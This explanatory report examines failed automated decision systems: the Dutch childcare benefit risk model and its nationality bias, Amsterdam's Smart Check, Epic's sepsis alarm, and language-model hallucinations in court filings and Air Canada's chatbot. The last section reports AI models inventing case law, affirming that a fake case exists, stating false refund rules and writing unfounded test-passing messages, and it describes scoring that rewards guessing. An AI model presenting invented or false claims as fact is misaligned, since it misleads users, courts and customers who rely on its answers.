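Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay a nursery or childminder. The amount depends mainly on their income and the hours of care. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2025), a junior finance minister, told parliament that monthly payments are always advances. The benefits office settles the final amount later. A family whose income rises during the year may therefore have to repay some of the benefit even if nobody has made a mistake.

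Until the end of 2019, however, officials applied the law so strictly that they could stop the benefit and reclaim it if information was missing or a parent had left a small part of their own share unpaid, according to a letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022). In a hypothetical case, a family's childcare costs €15,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €12,000 and the parents should pay €3,000. If they pay only €2,700, the nursery has received 98 per cent of its fees, so a proportionate rule would cut the benefit by 2 per cent, or €240. Under the strict rule, the parents could owe all €12,000.

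One mother faced large demands for eight benefit years. The authority reclaimed, withheld or offset more than €200,000, part of it rightly, according to the partisan news site De Dagelijkse Standaard's report on a November 2026 court judgment, *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The authority deducted the debts from her rent and healthcare benefits, and in 2017 it began taking part of her wages. She said she had twice lost her home because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this. The court held the state liable to her three children as well, but called the family's case exceptional.

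### How the model chose files

After Amnesty International criticised the model, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) explained to parliament how it worked. Staff at the benefits office, then a branch of the tax authority, built it in 2013 for childcare benefit and rent benefit. They started with past applications that colleagues had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. They also listed indicators that might help predict an error. For childcare benefit, these included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent was single, and the distance between home and childcare.

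The model based its scores on statistical links between these indicators and the errors. If errors were more common when the childcare was more than ten kilometres from home, for example, the model could raise the score of every such application. The better an indicator separated correct applications from incorrect ones, the more it affected the score. A low parental contribution often had a large effect, and because poorer families received the highest benefits, this indicator tended to single them out.

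Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The office included it partly because a benefit fraud involving Bulgarians was attracting attention at the time, and partly because staff had found more errors in foreigners' applications. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

Every month, before the payments went out, the model gave each new or changed application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2. The office sent the highest-scoring applications to its checkers, as many as they had time to check. There was no fixed cutoff, so an application that would be checked in a quiet month might be paid without a check in a busy one.

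The checkers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They compared the application with the legal requirements, asked for documents if something seemed wrong, and made the decision. Selection alone could do harm, because new applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. If parents did not send the documents, or the office failed to record them properly, the checker could wrongly cut the benefit.

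The results then went back into the model as new training examples, along with some applications that the office had selected at random.

### When checking one group creates the evidence against it

Feeding results back in this way can give a false picture of who makes mistakes. In the invented example below, two groups make mistakes equally often, but the office checks group A three times as often as the other group.

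| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applications with an error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications checked | 1,500 | 500 |
| Errors found | 150 | 50 |
| Errors found per 100 checks | 10 | 10 |

A manager who counts only the errors found may conclude that group A makes three times as many mistakes as group B. If the office then uses all 2,000 checks on group A, it will find about 200 errors there the next year and none in group B. These results will seem to support the manager's false belief, and the office will no longer be collecting the data on group B that could correct it.

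The Dutch model had some protection against this. It learned from correct applications as well as incorrect ones, so it could account for how many checks had found nothing. The random checks also included people the model would not have selected. According to the junior minister's 2021 letter, the nationality indicator lost influence as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

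Random selection doesn't help if the checks are biased. Suppose many people in group A struggle to understand the letters, so checkers wrongly record an error in 10 per cent of that group's correct applications, but in only 2 per cent of group B's. They would report errors in 285 of the 1,500 applications from group A (19 per cent) and 59 of the 500 from group B (about 12 per cent). A model trained on these results would rate group A as riskier, although both groups are equally careful.

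The Dutch office made false findings of this kind when documents went missing. The model was trained on the checkers' decisions, which probably included some of these findings, but there is no reliable way to tell how much they affected its scores.

### What the investigators found

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The office could have used less intrusive methods. The investigation also covered other uses of nationality and found three violations in all, two of them discriminatory, according to written questions from members of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said tax officials had misled his investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. In November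 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

Amnesty called the nationality indicator racial profiling and said it reflected an assumption that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud or crime, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

Removing that one indicator did not entirely remove nationality from the model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines a proxy as a feature correlated with something else, such as a postcode correlated with ethnicity. One proxy in the model was the age of an applicant's citizen service number. People born in the Netherlands usually get this number at birth, while immigrants get it after they arrive. The office wrote in its own privacy assessment that the indicator showed how long someone had been in the country.

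The office later analysed the roughly 79,000 people whom the model had selected and whose applications staff had checked between 2014 and 2019. The junior minister reported in 2022 that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. These proportions alone do not prove bias, because people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, so errors in their applications may also cost more. But the case for discrimination does not depend on the proportions, because the model explicitly raised the scores of people without Dutch nationality. Lacking Dutch nationality was never enough by itself to get someone selected.

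Parliament held two inquiries. The first, in December 2020, condemned the treatment of parents as an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The second reported in February 2024 that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any statistical correction for bias. It also found that the benefits office had confused error with fraud, since the model was originally meant to find applications that were likely to be wrong. These findings appear in the office's own study of the model's effects, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

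### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The benefits office's figures fit this description much better than the account in Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), which says that the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of people as a result of the system.

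The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, from just over 80,000 people. By January 2024, the state had recognised about 5,500 of these people as victims of the scandal. Even if the model had caused all their losses, they would make up only about one in eight of the 44,000 parents recognised by October 2026. The share could be higher, because the 5,500 figure is older. But the office used the model only before payments went out, not to select cases for the checks after the end of a benefit year, when it settled the final amount and could reclaim the advances.

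The office's study also tested whether its staff treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. Staff who had not worked on the model's cases went through 2,400 old applications, and two outside professors reviewed the method. The table compares childcare applications that the model selected with those the office selected because the benefit was high.

| | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
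|---|---|---|
| Applications examined | 600 | 600 |
| Staff asked for documents | 448 | 499 |
| No complete reply | 221 | 197 |
| Staff sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Staff marked the person for manual checks of all later changes | 233 | 186 |
| State later recognised the person as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The last row excludes a group of 100 in each sample whom the researchers had chosen because they were recognised victims. Apart from the marks for later checks, people in the two samples fared about equally badly, which suggests that the model's involvement had little effect on how harshly staff treated them. But this comparison covers only people the office checked. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of all applications the model selected, so selection was itself a serious risk, and the model was more likely to select poor and foreign applicants.

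Officials then made matters worse, often by stopping benefits without first sending the reminder the law required. In 100 of the sampled cases, the office had stopped a childcare benefit after the model selected the application. Staff had asked for documents in 92 of these cases and did not receive a complete reply in 88. They sent a reminder in only six of the 88. As in Michigan, officials often treated the lack of a reply as evidence against the person.

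The office could also label people as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could prevent them from getting a payment plan. It applied this label after about 12 per cent of the childcare applications that the model selected, but under 1 per cent of the rent applications. The researchers suggest this was likely because, for some periods, the office applied the label to any debt above a certain amount. The strict rule created large debts, which the office then treated as a sign of bad faith because of their size.

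The courts offered little protection. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019. The nearly 93,000 selected applications led to only about 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. In the childcare sample, 46 of 67 objections and requests for review succeeded, so many people who never objected probably also had a good case.

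The model may have done some harm in other ways. The office added its scores to files on suspected abuse and used them in work against terrorist financing, which the government had not previously disclosed to parliament. The consultancy PwC found that sharing the scores with joint investigation teams had not directly led to cuts in benefits. That finding does not rule out indirect effects, such as the suspicion a high score might create.

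### The count and the cost

By October 2026 about 70,000 people had registered as possible victims, and the state had recognised 44,000 of them, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget for putting things right was approaching €12 billion, not all of it yet spent. Recognised parents had received an average of just over €40,000 after their main assessment, according to the government website's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). By March 2026, about 19,000 had applied for further damages, and 3,300 of them had received compensation.

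Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, had been one of the first officials to warn that the authority was treating parents unjustly. She wants to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. According to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), she is unlikely to meet that deadline, and a further year would cost about €200 million.

The number of recognised victims may be far too high. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). Each received at least €30,000, or at least €600 million in total. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real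 victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2021 Amsterdam began trying to build a fairer model. The model, called Smart Check, was supposed to identify which applications for social assistance (a benefit for people with little or no other income) needed further investigation. According to the city's algorithm register, the model learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application. An employee then checked the cases it flagged.

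According to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by a technology speaker, Mark, the model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up the effects of individual facts so people can see how much each one raised or lowered the score. The city left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality, but when it tested whether the results still differed between groups, it found that the early model was biased against migrants and men.

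The engineers tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others, and then tested the revised model on real applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. Mark writes that the bias had shifted to women and Dutch nationals. The system was also not effective enough, according to the Pulitzer Center.

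The correction may have failed for several reasons. Reweighting can even out results on past applications, but new applicants may differ from past ones, a problem called distribution shift. The historical data also reflected earlier decisions about whom to investigate. If those decisions were biased, leaving nationality out of the model would not have removed their effect.

Some disagreements about fairness have no engineering solution. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications from one group need investigation, and 50 of 1,000 from another. A model flags 80 per cent of these in both groups, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Applicants who don't need investigation therefore face the same risk of being flagged in both groups. But 80 of 170 flags are correct in the first group (47 per cent), compared with 40 of 135 in the second (30 per cent). An imperfect model generally can't make both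 measures equal when the groups need investigation at different rates, so the city has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

Amsterdam invested a great deal of time and money in building a fair model and followed the recommended practices, but bias still appeared in live use. This was only one attempt, so it does not prove that a fair model is impossible. The city's precautions did help, because the trial revealed the bias and the city stopped. The national benefits office used its model for more than six years before it properly examined who was being selected and why.

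Better engineering could not have fixed the recovery law either. A perfectly accurate model would still have selected the hypothetical parents who underpaid by €300, and officials could still have demanded €12,000 from them. The benefits office says it still needs some form of risk selection because it can't check every application by hand. In December 2024 it was running a second trial of a new model for rent benefit.

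## A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It became one of the most widely used prediction models in medicine, with much less outside scrutiny than Amsterdam's welfare model, which the city tested on live applications and scrapped when the results were disappointing. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the sepsis model by 2021, when researchers published what they described as the first independent test. They found that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

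Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults with sepsis die in hospital or leave for hospice care. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in deaths. But early signs such as fever and a fast pulse are also common in much milder illnesses, so an alarm that recognised sepsis a few hours before the staff did could save lives.

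### What the model computed

Epic's original model was a logistic regression, a formula that weights facts from a patient's record and combines them into a score, here from 0 to 100. The company developed it using 405,000 patient encounters (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). One input, whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, later turned out to matter a great deal.

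The software recalculated every patient's score several times an hour and alerted staff when a score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

### How to measure an alarm

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis. A smoke alarm that never stopped ringing would have perfect sensitivity, but nearly all of its warnings would be false. The table below scales the results of the 2021 test to 1,000 hospital stays, rounded slightly so the totals agree.

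| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The alarm flagged 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Only 22 of its 181 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 12 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for a rare condition, because an alarm that never went off would have been right about 934 stays in 1,000, compared with 797 for this one.

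The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well the scores rank patients, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

### The first independent test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67 per cent) and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. Its AUC was 0.63. Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according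 to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Part of the gap arose because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria and a different time of onset. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be meaningful to patients or hospitals (University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

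An alarm is most useful when it finds patients whom doctors are slow to treat. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. In the rest of those stays, the patient either did not have sepsis or got antibiotics promptly.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, because its customers could see the full formula.

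The Michigan study does not show that the alarm harmed anyone. A patient the alarm misses should get the same care as they would have without it, unless staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics or draw staff away from sicker patients, but the study did not measure either effect.

### The doctors' suspicions in the data

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital to test whether the model could identify sepsis before doctors did. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. (A blood culture looks for microbes, and high lactate can mean that organs are short of oxygen.) They scored the model three times, leaving out more of the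 later predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the formal criteria or the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. The earlier results were better partly because the model's inputs included doctors' decisions. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order appears in the record, which raises the score and triggers an alert at 12:15. At one o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that includes predictions up to that point counts the alert as a 45-minute warning, although the doctor was already treating the patient.

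In 85 per cent of stays with sepsis, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians. After reading descriptions of eight real cases, they recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis.

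The doctors' orders don't explain the whole decline. Earlier predictions are harder for any model because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model is a fair guide, more than half of Epic's decline would have happened without the orders. Doctors also order lactate tests for reasons other than sepsis, so a test doesn't prove that they suspected it.

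According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced alerts. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among patients with a sepsis diagnosis would fall even if the alarm saved nobody.

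### From one hospital to another

A model's positive predictive value can change between hospitals even if the model works equally well in both. In Michigan, the sepsis model flagged 33 per cent of patients with sepsis and 17 per cent of those without it. At a hospital where only 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, those rates would produce about 7 correct alerts and 167 false ones per 1,000 stays. The positive predictive value would be 4 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in Michigan.

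The same fact in a patient's record can also mean different things at different hospitals. Antibiotics are weak evidence of infection at a hospital where surgeons routinely give them after operations, but much stronger evidence at one that reserves them for suspected infections. A model trained on records from the second hospital would raise too many alarms at the first.

Lyons and colleagues measured this variation in 2023 using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Epic's original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses (Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A reliable alarm would be especially valuable at these hospitals.

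Departments within the same hospital differ too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95 per cent of the clinical variables it examined had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38 per cent had one in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent link in all nine departments. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of patients, so differences in department size could explain part of the gap.

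### Epic's redesigned model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had each trained the model locally. The researchers set each threshold to catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the study.

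| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Median warning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 |

The new version beat the original at all four, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors acted, the new version kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic had therefore largely fixed the original's most serious fault.

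The table also shows why a hospital can't copy its neighbour's settings. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer cases in Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, where sepsis was three times as common. The researchers suggest that the model is better at recognising infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop during a complicated stay.

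Recording habits also affected the results. The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless the record contains a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a recorded blood count. This removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases in Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there instead of 60 per cent.

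Some alerts may also have counted as correct only because staff acted on them. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and staff who saw an alert could order both in response. The Dutch benefits model had a similar problem when officials' decisions became its training data. Sepsis rates did not rise after the four systems switched models, which suggests that the effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, which could have raised the earlier rates in the same way.

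Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area, by running the new model for more than five months without showing anyone its scores. They applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters and the same scores. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, but it did not fall when they used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff. In their discussion, they report no significant decline for predictions made before doctors recognised sepsis, which fits the culture and antibiotic results better than the lactate result.

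### When staff stop responding

Most studies give each patient one score per stay, usually the highest before sepsis begins. But staff see alerts as they arrive, and the same patient can trigger several. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the new model by stay and by individual prediction, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 by stay but 0.62 by prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24.

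Their study is a preprint, and the hospitals had not trained the model on their own patients. The locally trained models in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues did better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions of sepsis within the next four hours. But staff would still have had to assess between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in that time.

People who keep receiving false alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Unlike automation complacency, it develops because the machine is usually wrong. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to both alarm fatigue and staff workload.

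Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting repeats for a few hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later, correct alert.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts waited

Staff responded to a much larger share of alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a model developed at Johns Hopkins University with advice from nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts during 469,419 encounters at five hospitals. Staff assessed 89 per cent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of those they assessed. The 38 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with Epic's 12 per cent, because it depends on the staff's own judgement. The version used at one hospital also waited for a sign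 of organ damage before raising an alert, which can reduce false alarms but delay the warning.

A study in *Nature Medicine* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent, according to Physician's Weekly. Among patients whom the system had also marked as high risk, the rate was 4.5 points lower (Medical Xpress (2022)). Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health or another company, Basilea (Medical Xpress (2022)).

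TREWS had flagged every patient in this comparison, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and can't show how the patients would have fared without the system. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a team may have responded slowly because it was small or overwhelmed, which could also make a patient more likely to die. Doctors may also have hesitated over patients with confusing symptoms, who are harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for many such differences and described their result as an association.

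A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning the alarm at random. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of eleven studies, found only three that had measured the effects of alerts in real use, one of them a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. In that trial, 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60 per cent in the standard-care group. In April 2026, Dutta and colleagues were still calling for studies of how Epic's redesigned model affects patients.

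## Language models doing office work, 2023–2026

Epic's sepsis alarm, the cars, the order routers and the benefit systems were each built for one job and failed at it. People now use a single large language model for many unrelated jobs, so the same weakness can appear in a court filing, a chat with a customer and a consultant's footnotes. The best-documented weakness is *hallucination*, in which a model produces fluent text that presents something false as fact.

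### Why a language model produces fluent falsehoods

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given everything before it. Its training text contains many court citations, nearly all in the same form: two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page and a year. The model reproduces that form almost perfectly, but it can reproduce a particular case only if the training text covered it well enough. Otherwise, it still produces a likely continuation, which looks just like a real citation. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects such errors, gives much the same explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Later training can make this worse. Suppose a developer scores a model on 100 questions, with one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank.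 A model that answers only the 70 questions it reliably gets right scores 70. If it also guesses at the other 30 and gets six right, it scores 76 but makes 24 false statements. A developer who goes by the score will therefore prefer the model that guesses.

The same problems occur outside law. A refund rule, a footnote and a message that a program has passed its tests all have a standard form, and the same model writes them all in the same way. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on how to study hallucination, lists limited data, the way models generate text and badly chosen training goals among its causes. It also warns that an authoritative style may lead readers to trust a false answer or to skim it. People often hedge when they are unsure of a fact, which shows readers where to check, but a model's wording is a much less reliable guide to where its errors are.

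### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted federal cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, but his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to them. So he used ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine".

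In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what happened from Schwartz's prompts. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it produced general statements without cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases". He worded each request as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT produced text to match.

At least six of the decisions cited in the resulting brief did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed real judges and the docket number of a different case. It began as a claim over one man's death, then became another man's claim that an airline had refused to let him board. It also cited several other nonexistent cases.

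Schwartz looked up *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He told the court that he had thought a case might be unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make one up. Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, but LoDuca read it only for style and grammar. Under federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made reasonable inquiries, so both men should have checked. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not locate most of the cases.

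When Castel ordered copies of the decisions, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer that it "does indeed exist". This answer could not verify the case because it came from the same process as the error, and a different model may share the error.

Castel saw nothing improper in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool. He punished Schwartz and LoDuca for failing to check the cases and then standing by them, which he considered bad faith. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they and their firm had to pay a total of $5,000 and write to Mata and every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

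A conventional legal database returns nothing when no case matches a search, so it gives the lawyer no invented case to cite. Schwartz had tried such a service first and given up on it. But invented cases can still enter the established databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to his order as a warning, and that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American services, both took in its full text, with links to the other false citations, and removed it within days.

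### The growth of Charlotin's database

Charlotin's database lists court and tribunal decisions from around the world. It includes decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing way and in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits false citations that no court mentioned. Some of the decisions contain only a warning, so the total is not a count of penalties.

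Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. The table combines that total with Charlotin's own count in May and two earlier counts from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
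| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total has grown nearly fifteenfold in sixteen months, but the pace has been steady since December 2025. Each date is when Charlotin's list reached that total, which may be some time after the courts ruled.

People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries, and they often have nobody to check their work. In June 2023, eight days before Castel's order, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of one such person, who had cited two invented cases, and ordered payment of the other side's costs. Lawyers appear in 587 American entries. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of these. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was about $110,000, though some sums include the other side's legal fees.

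The problem has continued despite three years of publicity. In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions he cited or misrepresented them. The chatbot Claude had written the brief. After a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, The Straits Times reports.

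Some people may now rely on a language model without choosing to use one. *AI 'hallucinations' in court* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor in England who cited a non-existent case. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", and the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

### Air Canada's refund rule

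Customers who ask a company for advice are usually much less able than lawyers to spot a mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact the airline did not allow applications after travel, as it explained on a page linked in the same answer.

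Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week of the first booking, and spent months trying to recover the difference. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Christopher Rivers (2024), who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

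Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He considered the chatbot part of the company's website, and the company responsible for everything on it.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He placed the duty to check on the airline and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

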